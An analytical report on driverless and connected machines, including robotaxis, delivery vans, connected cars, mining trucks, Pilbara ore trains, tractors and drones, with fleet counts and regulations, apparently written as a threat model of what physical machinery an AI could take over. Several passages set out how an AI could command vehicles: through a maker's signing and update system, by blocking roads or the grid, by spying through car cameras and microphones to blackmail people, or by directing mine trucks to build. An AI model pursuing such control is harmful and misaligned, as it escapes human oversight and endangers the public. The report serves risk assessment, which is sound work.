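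Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns, ran much smaller robotaxi services at the start of 2026. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring from the passenger seat of every car, and began removing these employees from some cars in January 2026. Zoox carries passengers in a vehicle without a steering wheel, so nobody on board can take over by hand.

Falling prices make larger fleets easier to afford. Baidu's RT6, a car designed as a robotaxi, costs 204,600 yuan (about $30,000), 60 per cent less than its predecessor, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026). Ma (2026) reports in *Pony.ai’s autonomous-driving distance tops 100m km as China scales up L4 commercialization* that the parts of Pony.ai's self-driving kit are 70 per cent cheaper than in the previous generation. ChinaTechNews cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China could have a million robotaxis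 by 2035. If China has about 6,000 now, its fleet would have to double every 15 months to reach a million by then, which is slower than WeRide is growing today.

### How the car drives itself

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a robotaxi's lane, and a cyclist is about to overtake both of them.

Most robotaxis detect the van and the cyclist with three kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and can pick up the van's flashing hazard lights. Radar measures how fast things are moving, even in fog. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 0.4 millionths of a second has hit something 60 metres away. A huge number of these measurements together form a three-dimensional picture of the street. Tesla relies on cameras and does not use lidar.

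The car also has a detailed map. Before opening in a city, a company usually drives the streets with sensors and records the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. WeRide has just begun to do this in Madrid. The car can match its lidar picture to the map to work out where it is to within a few centimetres, more precisely than ordinary satellite navigation can.

A computer in the car combines all this many times a second. It identifies the objects around the car and predicts where each will go next. Here it predicts that the van will stay where it is and the cyclist will pass in about three seconds. It then compares possible paths, rejects those that come too close to the cyclist, and chooses to wait, then steer round the van. Finally, it sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The computer has to be on board so that the car can keep driving safely if it loses its mobile connection.

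Developers used to write many of the rules for such decisions by hand, but the software now learns most of them. Pony.ai first trains its model on human driving. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly drives through simulated traffic and adjusts its decisions according to the results. This lets the model practise rare and dangerous situations that few recordings contain. Baidu's simulator, Apollo World, generates artificial camera and lidar data for the same purpose. Baidu says the simulator can produce up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, as much as one test car with a safety driver covers in about three years.

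A robotaxi carries passengers only within its service area, where its maker has mapped the roads, tested the car and got permission to operate. On 1 September, Waymo's areas ranged from 50 square miles in cities such as Dallas and Houston to 350 in Phoenix, and together covered about 1,600. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion within a single week of October. Waymo still serves less than 0.1% of US land, but a much larger share of the population. Pony.ai's largest area, in Guangzhou, covers more than 1,000 square kilometres (about 390 square miles).

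When the computer can't find a path it rates as safe, the car slows down and stops, at the roadside if possible. It can then request help from a remote employee, as Waymo's cars in California did about once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026. Stopping is usually a good choice for one car, but many cars stopping at once can block a city's streets, as happened with Waymo's cars during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 and with Apollo Go's in Wuhan in March 2026.

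A robotaxi meets all four conditions for a machine that an AI could direct. An AI that could send it trips wouldn't need to know how to drive, because the onboard computer does that. But a robotaxi can only travel from place to place, so it can't, for example, load a parcel into its own boot. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that Waymo's cars couldn't close doors that passengers had left open, so the company paid food couriers to do it.

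### Rides and empty miles

California publishes the best data on what robotaxis do. Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50 per cent more than in September 2025. But rides over the whole third quarter fell 3 per cent from the second, to 4.08 million. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and only began returning to them at the end of July.

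Waymo had roughly 2,150 cars in California at the start of September, so each averaged about 24 rides a day. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so each car carried passengers about 100 miles a day. Chinese companies reported similar numbers of rides per car. Pony.ai reported 23 a day in Shenzhen in February 2026, and WeRide reported 21 a day in China in the third quarter, with 33 on its best day.

Waymo probably gives fewer rides nationwide than Herger's estimate of around 4 million a month. Herger assumed 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone and scaled up to the whole fleet. But in July and August, Waymo averaged only 288,000 rides a week in all of California, or about 1.25 million a month, so the Bay Area figure must be too high. At 24 rides a day each, 4,000 cars would give just under 3 million rides a month, and cars in newer cities may well be less busy.

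Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 47.9 per cent of them without a passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a car has to reach its next passenger and go back to charge. But miles without an assigned ride rose by half in three months. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may have been preparing new areas, or the freeway pause may have left cars in the wrong places. These causes can't be distinguished from the data.

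Rides therefore don't increase in proportion to the number of cars. In a small fleet, an extra car shortens the wait and attracts customers. Once a district has enough cars, a new one takes some of its rides from the others. Huxiu makes this argument about Shenzhen, where Apollo Go's driverless rides rose by about 170 per cent in one quarter. Baidu didn't say how many cars it had added there, so it's unclear whether each car provided more rides.

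Safety records also affect how quickly these fleets can grow. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291, although its cars drove 18 per cent further. The rate was 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting every contact, however slight.

### How China's regulators stopped the growth

In April 2026, China stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). After the Wuhan outage, the industry ministry and two other agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own programmes. The suspension stopped companies from adding robotaxis to existing fleets, starting new pilots or entering new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu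 outage Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters couldn't confirm the report at the time, and the ministries didn't answer its questions.

The halt applied to the whole industry, even though only Baidu's cars had failed. China could impose it because it controls how many cars a company may run, as well as where. Factories could keep building robotaxis, but the cars couldn't carry passengers without permits.

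The halt had at least loosened by autumn. Pony.ai said in November that it had added newly permitted driverless cars to its Shanghai service, though it didn't say when it got the permits. WeRide added almost 500 robotaxis between the end of July and the end of October, only about 200 of them in the Middle East. This is weaker evidence than Pony.ai's statement, because some of the rest may be in other foreign markets or waiting for permits. The end of the halt is hard to date because the halt became known through unnamed sources.

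Service has been slower to recover in Wuhan. Baidu stopped taking paid bookings across the city after the outage, and service later resumed in some areas. In November, local officials said Apollo Go was running road tests in the city's economic development zone to prepare for a return in stages. The Chinese business magazine Caixin found that the safety reviews had slowed several companies' expansion, according to Huxiu.

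American regulators control where robotaxis go more than how many there are. In August 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The number of counties in which Waymo reports its service rose from five to 18, and Waymo could largely decide how many cars to put there. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles, so a nationwide halt like China's would have been harder to impose.

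### Freight trucks

Driverless trucks are well established in mines, but far fewer work on public roads, probably hundreds rather than thousands. A motorway has no cyclists and few junctions, which should make driving easier. The difficulty is the truck's weight and speed. The distance a vehicle needs to stop, once the brakes are on, is

d = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a is how strongly it brakes. A car at 50 km/h that slows by 7 metres per second every second stops in about 14 metres. A loaded truck at 105 km/h that slows by 4 needs over 100 metres. Its sensors must therefore recognise a tyre or a stopped car from much further away, and it can't simply stop in its lane when the computer is unsure, because the traffic behind it is fast too.

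The American company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. It soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request, although the software still drove. It entered 2026 with plans for hundreds of driverless trucks.

Pony.ai's new heavy truck went into mass production in summer 2026. Ma reports that the company plans to deploy 500 to 1,000 of them over two to three years, for long-distance freight, bulk cargo and ports. Even 1,000 trucks would be a small number compared with its robotaxi fleet. In November the company was still preparing regular service at a port in Shenzhen and in the nearby city of Jiangmen.

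Pony.ai's truck business earned $18.0 million in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than its robotaxis did, but it may still run few driverless trucks. The business already brought in $40 million in 2024, well before the new model, and most of its 2025 income came from carrying freight for one customer, the logistics company Sinotrans. People probably sat in the cab for most of those trips.

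### Delivery vans

The largest driverless fleet on public roads may be China's delivery vans. In many Chinese cities, small electric vans without a cab take parcels from a sorting depot to a local delivery station, where couriers collect them for the last stretch. The main makers are Neolix and Zelos. Neolix said in late 2025 that it had deployed more than 10,000 vans, about as many as the four largest robotaxi operators had in total a year later. Zelos has thousands more, so these vans very probably outnumber robotaxis.

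Driverless vans are easier to deploy than robotaxis. They carry no passengers, so they can drive slowly, brake hard and wait behind an obstacle for several minutes. They also repeat a few fixed routes, so the company has to map and test only those streets. A van without seats, a cab or a steering wheel is cheap to build as well.

Pony.ai has begun producing a driverless light truck and is preparing the first deployments with logistics companies in China's biggest cities. WeRide has about 1,800 Level 4 vehicles besides its robotaxis, including small buses and road sweepers. One of its buses now runs at Zurich airport without a safety monitor.

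A delivery van would be more useful than a robotaxi to an AI moving goods, because the van has cargo space and regular routes between places that handle parcels. But it has no arm, so people generally load it at the depot and unload it at the other end.

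## Internet-connected passenger cars

Private cars outnumber robotaxis by about 100,000 to one, and roughly a quarter of them have a built-in mobile connection to their maker. Nearly all still need a person in the driver's seat, so they do not meet the last of the four conditions. Many can, however, steer themselves for long stretches under supervision.

### How many cars

Each row in the table below is a subset of the row above it. Measured figures come from a company or an analyst's count, and inferred figures depend on assumptions.

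| Cars | Number at end of 2025 | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| All cars on the road | 1.2 to 1.4 billion | Inferred |
| With an active built-in data link | 338 million | Measured, by analysts |
| That also accept over-the-air updates to driving functions | about 50 million (20 to 100 million) | Inferred, weakly |
| That also have electronically commanded steering, brakes and throttle | about 40 million (15 to 90 million) | Inferred, weakly |
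| That also have active software to steer themselves under supervision | 1.1 million Teslas, plus Chinese cars | Measured for Tesla only |

*Vehicle Use Indicators, World, 1950-2025* gives 6.9 people for each registered car, or about 1.2 billion cars for a population of 8.2 billion. The higher total comes from the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. Its sales figures imply that nearly 70 million electric cars were sold from 2021 to 2025, and it puts electric cars at about 5 per cent of the world's stock.

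The analyst firm Berg Insight estimates the number of connected cars at 338 million, according to I-Connect007. The firm expects the number to grow by 11.5 per cent a year, which would bring it to about 377 million at the end of 2026 and double it in a little over six years. In 2025, 83 per cent of new cars sold had a built-in internet connection.

Berg Insight's *Number of Connected Cars with Embedded OEM Telematics Systems* (2025) counted 286.6 million subscribers in 2024, while Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast* estimated 362 million connected cars that year. The higher figure probably includes cars whose connection no longer works or whose owners have stopped paying for it, since the forecast discusses "inactive connected cars" as a source of revenue for phone companies.

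The third row is much less certain, because there seems to be no public count of cars that accept updates to their driving functions. Many connected cars use their connection only for things like emergency calls, maps and door locks. The estimate of 50 million assumes that half of the 70 million electric cars accept such updates, and one in ten of the roughly 150 million other connected cars sold from 2023 to 2025. The low figure assumes a quarter of the electric cars and none of the others do, and the high figure assumes three quarters of the electric cars and a third of the others do.

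The fourth row is only slightly smaller because most cars with updatable driving functions are new enough to have both adaptive cruise control and lane centring, which require a throttle, brakes and steering that a computer can control. Many more cars have such actuators but can't receive new driving software remotely, so the third step excludes them.

### From the modem to the wheels

A command from outside the car passes through five kinds of parts on its way to the brakes.

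1. The modem receives it over the mobile network. It usually sits in a telematics control unit, which also sends out data such as the car's location, speed and battery charge.
2. The gateway, a computer between the modem and the rest of the car, lets permitted messages through and blocks others.
3. The internal network carries the message. A common type is the CAN bus, a pair of wires shared by many devices. In its original design, a message has a label for its content but no proof of who sent it.
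4. A control unit, a small computer responsible for one function, reads the message. The brake unit compares the request with the wheel speeds and the position of the pedal, then works out how much pressure to apply.
5. The actuators, here a pump and valves, press the pads against the discs. Other control units run the steering motor and the throttle or drive motor.

In *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), its proposed rule on Chinese and Russian car technology, the US Bureau of Industry and Security argues that self-driving software could affect nearly every part of a car because it exchanges messages with so many control units. A malicious update could, for example, make the software open a door while the car is moving.

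### Why updating the screen is different from braking

The entertainment screen usually has its own computer, and a bad update there may leave the driver without music or navigation. To reach the brakes through that computer, an attacker has to get past the gateway and then either replace the brake unit's software, which normally happens while the car is parked, or send live braking requests. These requests have to arrive many times a second in the format the brake unit accepts, and the unit may reject them if they are out of sequence or conflict with its own sensors.

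To protect updates from tampering, the maker signs them, using a secret key to calculate a code from the new software. The car checks the code with a matching public key before installing the update. If an outsider has changed even one character, the check fails. But the check shows only that someone with access to the key approved the software, so it doesn't protect against an AI or an employee who can use the maker's signing system.

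The bureau similarly concludes that security standards mostly protect cars from outsiders, and that no standard can protect a car from its maker or from main suppliers with privileged access. Companies told the bureau that suppliers can often update their parts independently, and that carmakers don't always know who has access to a car's software.

The driver can usually override a bad command. In most cars, the brake pedal still has a hydraulic connection to the wheels and the steering wheel still has a mechanical one, and makers limit the steering motor's force so that a person can overpower it. Overriding a command is harder when it comes as a surprise at high speed, and impossible when the car is empty.

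Distance also limits live control. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 5 metres during a delay of a fifth of a second. The average connected car used about 6.2 gigabytes of data in all of 2025. A single video stream at 5 megabits per second would use that much in under three hours. It would therefore be very hard for an AI in a data centre to steer millions of cars directly. Sending each car software that can drive, and after that only a destination, would work better.

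In 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed what can happen without these protections by taking control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They got in through the entertainment system and rewrote the software on a chip that connected it to the car's internal network. The chip accepted the new software because it didn't check for a signature. They could cut the engine's power to the wheels at speed, but they could disable the brakes only when the car was going slowly and turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

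Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States and mailed USB sticks to owners because it couldn't send the fix over the air. A maker can now repair many cars overnight through its update system, and anyone who controls that system can change the cars just as quickly. Toyota alone had nearly 29 million connected cars in 2024, according to Berg Insight.

### Private cars that steer themselves

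Tesla has the best-documented fleet. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, can steer, brake and change lanes all the way to a destination while the driver watches the road. *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026) reports 1.74 million active FSD users at the end of September 2026, 67 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles in 16 months. InsideEVs gives 1.1 million for the end of 2025.

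The figure includes monthly subscribers and people who bought the software outright, but not free trials. It doesn't measure how much the software drives. In nine European Union countries, more than 100,000 users have driven over 160 million kilometres with it, an average of roughly 1,600 kilometres each.

Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars in total (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). About one in six of them now has active Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, up from about 12 per cent in October 2025 (42how, 2025, *Tesla's AI Advancements*). The share will probably keep rising, because more than 75 per cent of new Teslas in North America came with FSD in the third quarter, up from just over 55 per cent in the second (EVwire). Many of the other Teslas have the same cameras and computers, and lack active FSD only because it hasn't been paid for or permitted. The number of Teslas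 that could technically run FSD is therefore well above 1.74 million.

If those 1.74 million cars could safely drive without supervision, they would form a fleet about 160 times as large as those of the four largest robotaxi operators combined. Tesla promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*), but it has missed similar targets for years. On the call, Tesla skipped a question about upgrades for cars with HW3, an older onboard computer. If those cars need new computers, Tesla can't convert them with a software update alone.

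Chinese makers may have more such cars than Tesla. BYD began putting its God's Eye driver-assistance system in nearly all its models in 2025 and said late that year that it had sold more than 2 million cars with it. Huawei, which supplies similar software to several brands, passed a million cars in the same year. These figures are hard to compare with Tesla's because they count cars fitted with a system rather than active users, and the cheaper versions of BYD's system steer mainly on motorways. Both figures are about a year old, and more than 13 million electric cars were sold in China in 2025 alone, so the current totals are surely higher. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, concedes that the company has no real lead over its rivals in China.

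### Security rules and bans

Two United Nations regulations set the main international rules for car software. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to show that they manage cybersecurity risks throughout a car's life and watch for attacks. Regulation 156 requires them to protect updates from tampering, record which software each car has, and keep the car safe if an update fails. The European Union has applied both to nearly all new cars since July 2024. The United States doesn't apply them. China introduced its own similar standards for new models in January 2026.

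These regulations make an attack like the one on the Jeep much harder, but they depend on the maker being trustworthy. The US rule on Chinese and Russian technology is meant to address the risk that it isn't. According to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026), the software part of the rule took effect on 17 March 2026. Makers now need special permission to sell new cars in the United States with connectivity or self-driving software that Chinese or Russian entities have developed or altered since that date. The software restrictions on sales apply from model year 2027, and the restrictions on connectivity hardware apply from model year 2030.

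The permits are hard to track because the Commerce Department doesn't publish its decisions. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Volvo Cars, which has a Chinese majority owner, received a permit. Ford applied for one to cover an SUV. American engineers develop the SUV's software, but a Chinese factory installs it. The rule doesn't cover cars already on the road, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains, so it will change the American fleet slowly.

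Congress may soon go further. In early December 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Stumpf, in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, expects the House to vote the following week, when the bill would need a two-thirds majority. The latest House text also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026).

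A Chinese national standard will require new models with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management from January 2027 (Kong, 2026, *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*). The American measures restrict who may control the connection to a car. Neither the standard nor these measures would stop an AI that a car's approved maker had put in charge of its updates.

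### What a car can do without hands

An AI could use cars for surveillance, as well as driving them, blocking roads with them or preventing them from starting. Many cars have cameras on all sides, and some have cameras and microphones inside to recognise the driver's face and voice. An AI with access to millions of them could follow people's movements and overhear private conversations. That could help it persuade or blackmail people into doing physical work.

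If a million plugged-in electric cars began charging at 7 kilowatts at the same moment, they would add 7 gigawatts to demand, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. A sudden jump like that could destabilise a grid. Some newer models can also feed electricity back to the grid, but an owner has to plug the car in first.

Musk suggested in October 2025 that Tesla might use the computers in idle cars to run AI models. These computers are far weaker than data-centre chips and have slow connections, so they would suit many small, separate jobs better than training a large model.

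A car can also use its weight to push a light obstacle or break through a gate, but this is far more useful for destroying things than for making them. A car that could drive itself could carry several hundred kilograms of cargo but, like a robotaxi, couldn't load or unload itself. After a few hundred kilometres, it would need a person to refuel or recharge it.

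## Driverless machines in mines and on farms

Mines had driverless vehicles long before cities did. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu (2026) dates its first commercial system to 2008. Driverless mining trucks can tip out their own loads, which can weigh more than 360 tonnes. Nearly 8,000 of these trucks were working in the world's mines in mid-2026, about three quarters of them in China. Many more farm machines than that have satellite guidance, but nearly all tractors still have a driver.

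### How many trucks

The analyst firm GlobalData tracks driverless haul trucks at surface mines. The trade site Mining Technology reports the firm's counts for 2024 and 2025, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) gives the latest count.

| | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
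| World | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

Australia had 1,024 of the trucks in 2025, Canada 344 and Chile 208. The 2026 count includes trucks that are ready for driverless work but may still have a driver. In 2025, Mining Technology forecast that the world total would reach almost 5,000 by the end of 2030, but the total passed that number within a year. Nearly all of the growth was in China, and the fleet elsewhere grew by less than 6 per cent in the year to July 2026.

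Chinese industry figures are much higher. According to *矿山生产向绿向智转型* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, suppliers had shipped nearly 8,500 driverless systems for mining trucks in China by the end of June 2026, and nearly 6,000 were in operation. This looks closer to the truth than GlobalData's 3,843. EACON, the largest Chinese supplier, had over 3,100 trucks running at the time. Under GlobalData's count, that would leave only about 700 for all its rivals, but one of them, CiDi, has shipped more than 1,900, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026). Some of CiDi's trucks went abroad or may not be running yet, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

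Adding GlobalData's count for other countries to the Chinese figure gives about 7,800 trucks worldwide. The Chinese industry expects to ship another 1,500 systems in the second half of 2026. If mines use all of them, the world total will be a little over 9,000 by the end of the year.

China's open-pit coal mines had 88 driverless trucks in 2020, according to a coal association official cited by LINE TODAY, and more than 4,000 by the end of 2025. The fleet doubled about every 11 months over that period. Adoption is still uneven. The energy newspaper 中国能源报 (2026) reported in August that Ordos, one of China's main coal-producing cities, had only 195 driverless vehicles in its open-pit mines.

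Outside China, Caterpillar and Komatsu dominate. Caterpillar had 827 driverless trucks working at the end of 2025, up from 690 a year earlier, according to InvestMETS's *Caterpillar powers on* (2026). Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in April 2026. The two figures add up to almost exactly GlobalData's total for the rest of the world, so that part of its count is probably sound. Caterpillar aims to have more than 2,000 driverless trucks by 2030, which will require automating competitors' trucks and selling to small quarries, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025).

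The Chinese trucks are much smaller, so China's share of the work is lower than its share of the trucks. Komatsu's most common driverless model carries 290 tonnes, while the electric trucks at China's Yimin coal mine carry 90. If all the trucks in China carried 90 tonnes and all those elsewhere carried 290, each of the two fleets could move roughly 540,000 tonnes in a single trip.

### One coal mine in Inner Mongolia

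Shengli East No. 2 is an open-pit coal mine near the city of Xilinhot. It runs 260 driverless electric trucks, according to *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily. A single dispatch platform directs all the trucks.

Automation in mines has so far mainly reached haulage, though Economic Daily's industry sources expect it to spread to drilling, blasting and digging. In a typical open pit, a rig drills a pattern of holes, a crew fills them with explosive, and everyone leaves the area before the blast. An operator then digs out the broken rock with a huge shovel and drops it into a truck. China Daily's *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (2025) describes another Chinese coal mine, Heidaigou, where the operator of a 700-tonne shovel still does the digging, but with a joystick in a control room, away from the dust.

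The dispatch software has to choose a shovel for each empty truck. In a simple version of the problem, the truck's wait at a shovel is

wait = max(0, n × s − t)

where n is the number of trucks ahead of it, s is the time the shovel needs to load each one, and t is the truck's driving time. Suppose loading takes three minutes. A shovel four minutes away with four trucks ahead would keep the truck waiting for eight minutes, so loading would start after 12. A shovel nine minutes away with two trucks ahead could start as soon as the truck arrived. The software should therefore choose the more distant shovel.

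Real dispatching is harder because every choice changes the queues for later trucks. In *Real-time scheduling method for unmanned mining trucks*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise most existing methods for considering only the trucks already on their way.

The truck then drives itself along a mapped road, using satellite positioning, cameras and lidar. Mine roads move as the shovels dig, so the map goes out of date quickly. At Yimin, sensor data from the trucks update a shared map within minutes, according to 环球网. At the dump, the truck turns, backs up and tips out its load without help.

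Driverless mine trucks often share roads with pickups, road graders and water carts driven by people. In many mines, each of these vehicles carries a transmitter that sends its position to the driverless trucks. ForConstructionPros' *Caterpillar Minestar Command Enables Autonomous Hauling* explains that Caterpillar's trucks combine this kind of proximity warning with their own sensors, and slow down or stop when they are likely to meet another vehicle. Mines have also traditionally kept driverless trucks in closed zones, but International Mining reports that the industry is moving away from such zones and that China has already started.

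At Shengli East, control-room staff watch each truck's position and condition on a large screen. Staff in mines of this kind also close roads, change which shovels have priority, and decide what to do when a truck stops for something it can't identify. If the obstacle is a fallen rock, somebody has to drive out and move it.

Machines now also change the trucks' 1,056 kilowatt-hour batteries at Shengli East. A similar swap takes six minutes at Yimin. A person usually refuels driverless trucks that run on diesel. People also repair the engines, radios and sensors, and change the tyres, which are about four metres high on the largest trucks. Economic Daily describes this maintenance as complicated and costly.

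The driverless trucks at Shengli East do about as much work as trucks with drivers. In January, 中国能源报 reported output of 98 and 107 per cent of a human driver's at two other Chinese coal mines. The operator of Yimin claims 120 per cent. All these figures seem to come from mines or suppliers with an interest in the technology, but they are close enough to each other to suggest that driverless trucks at least match the output of trucks with drivers.

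Suppliers also say that their trucks work in snow, fog and temperatures of −40°C. But Economic Daily reports that extreme weather and damaged roads still limit what the system can recognise and handle. Zhang Yongxian, who works in the mine's project office, lists these among the next problems to solve. A customer's account of these limits is probably better evidence than a supplier's claims.

An AI that controlled the dispatch platform could send all 260 trucks anywhere on the map, but they would have nothing to carry unless a person or another machine kept digging.

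### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The mining company Rio Tinto's AutoHaul trains are probably the largest driverless land vehicles in the world. They carry iron ore to ports from mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. The first driverless delivery was in July 2018, and the system was in use across the network by the end of that year.

The network had more than 1,700 kilometres of track and about 200 locomotives at that time. A typical train has three locomotives and around 240 wagons, is about 2.4 kilometres long and carries some 28,000 tonnes. The fleet was therefore large enough for a little over 60 trains, though some locomotives are always in the workshop or on other duties. An average round trip is about 800 kilometres and takes around 40 hours, including loading and unloading.

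Controllers in Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometres away, set the routes and monitor the trains, but the onboard system drives them, controlling speed and braking within the signalling limits. Cameras monitor the public level crossings. Driving a train is simpler than driving a truck in a pit because a train needs no steering and the company controls the track.

Remote staff can stop a train or let it continue, but they can't replace a broken coupling or free a jammed brake. A field crew has to do that, and may have to travel for hours to reach the train. The locomotives still have cabs so that a driver can take over. In May 2024 a driverless train ran into a line of broken-down wagons near Karratha. Nobody was hurt, but clearing derailed wagons and repairing track takes a large crew with heavy equipment.

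Rio Tinto also uses driverless trucks and drills. Zhao Hongze, a mining professor cited in 中国能源报, says Rio Tinto's fully unmanned mine project can be more than ten times as productive as a traditional mine. Removing drivers can't account for that, since driverless trucks elsewhere only roughly match human-driven ones. Zhao may mean output per worker, or be comparing a very modern mine with a very old one.

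### Tractors with and without a driver

Satellite guidance is routine on large farms. A receiver on the tractor combines satellite signals with corrections from a fixed station, which can cut the error to two or three centimetres. Software then steers the tractor along straight, evenly spaced lines so that it doesn't miss a strip or sow one twice. About 70 per cent of large US crop farms and about half of midsize ones used such steering in 2023, according to the US Department of Agriculture.

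These tractors still need a driver in the cab, who watches the plough or seeder behind, clears blockages, refills the seed and stops for obstacles. Like most connected cars, they therefore fail the fourth condition for a machine that an AI could direct.

Tractors that work with an empty cab are rare. The American manufacturer John Deere presented one in January 2022 and a second version of the system, with 16 cameras, in January 2025. The farmer drives the tractor to the field, gets out and starts it from a phone. If the cameras pick up something the software doesn't recognise, the tractor stops and waits for a person to decide. Going into 2026, Deere offered the system mainly for tillage, which means breaking up the soil. Deere wants to automate the whole growing cycle for maize and soybeans by 2030.

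Tillage is a good first job to automate because a badly tilled strip can be worked again the next day, while a blocked seeder can leave part of a field empty for a season. Harvesting is even harder to automate than seeding because the machine has to adjust to the crop and unload grain as it moves. Deere's rival AGCO sells a kit for one part of that job, driving a tractor with a grain cart alongside the harvester. In Japan, Kubota and Yanmar have for several years sold tractors that can work a field while a person watches from nearby.

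There seems to be no public count of tractors that work with nobody in the cab, but they probably number a few thousand at most. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 19,500 agricultural robots sold in 2024, but that includes other machines, such as milking robots. Monarch, a Californian start-up, had sold only a few hundred of its electric tractors when it warned staff in late 2025 that it might close. One of its dealers had sued it, alleging that the tractors couldn't drive themselves as promised. Spraying drones are far more common on farms than driverless tractors.

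### Why mines came first

Mines have several advantages over cities for driverless trucks. Mine owners control who enters, so the trucks encounter few outsiders and don't need permission to use public roads. The trucks repeat the same few routes thousands of times, and they can usually stop in uncertain situations without blocking anything but other trucks.

Labour is expensive too, because a truck that runs day and night needs several drivers. In Australia, companies often have to fly them in and house them near the mine. Even in China, where wages are lower, the national coal association estimates that 100 driverless trucks save about 40 million yuan ($5.6 million) a year in drivers' pay, according to Tech Edition (2025). If a driver costs 120,000 yuan a year, the saving per truck equals the pay of between three and four drivers.

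Farms are private and have few people on them, but driverless machines save less money there than in mines. A mining truck may work 6,000 hours a year and a tractor perhaps 500, mostly in a few busy weeks, so the cost of cameras and computers is much harder to recover on a farm. Small quarries have the same problem. In *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem*, Caterpillar compares a mine with more than 100 trucks running around the clock to a quarry with four that work ten hours a day. Driverless machines can also face legal obstacles on private land. As late as 2025, California's workplace safety rules required an operator at the controls of a self-propelled farm machine, even in an empty field.

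### Using the machines elsewhere

Mining trucks are of little use outside a mine or a very large construction site. The biggest are wider than two lanes of road and weigh about 260 tonnes empty, so they would crush many bridges. Companies usually take them apart to move them. The Pilbara trains can go only where Rio Tinto has laid track. Within those limits, these machines do far more physical work than other driverless vehicles. An AI that also controlled shovels could use the trucks to build dams, dig canals or level the ground for factories.

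Driverless-truck software is easier to move than the trucks themselves. EACON's system runs on several makers' vehicles, and Epiroc, a Swedish equipment maker, has converted 78 Caterpillar and Hitachi trucks to driverless operation at the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia. A new site still needs a map, a radio network, positioning equipment and suitable roads. Lin Qiao, a vice president at EACON, told Tech Edition that smaller mines tend to have more complicated layouts, which makes driverless trucks harder to use.

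Tractors are much more adaptable. They can travel on ordinary roads, pull trailers, power pumps and lift pallets with a front loader. Many already have electronic steering and satellite guidance, so a kit of cameras and a computer could make some of them driverless. But someone would have to install each kit, and on most farms a person still has to hitch the plough or trailer, connect its hoses and fill the tank.

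## Civilian drones

The world probably has around 20 million civilian drones, but most weigh a kilogram or less and carry only a camera. Agricultural spraying drones do much heavier work, and more than 600,000 made by the Chinese company DJI were in use at the end of 2025. A person has to refill each one after about every ten minutes of work.

### What the registers count

| Place | Official total | What it counts |
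|---|---|---|
| United States | 837,513 (November 2025) | Commercial drones plus recreational owners |
| China, aviation regulator | 3.287 million (end of 2025) | Registered drones |
| China, industry ministry | over 5.29 million (end of 2025) | Units registered in the ministry's system |
| Europe | over 2 million (undated) | Registered operators |

The American total, from the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025), counts both drones and people. It is the sum of 453,635 commercial drones, 12,544 paper registrations and 371,334 recreational flyers, who each register once no matter how many drones they own. Drones under 250 grams that are flown only for fun don't need to be registered.

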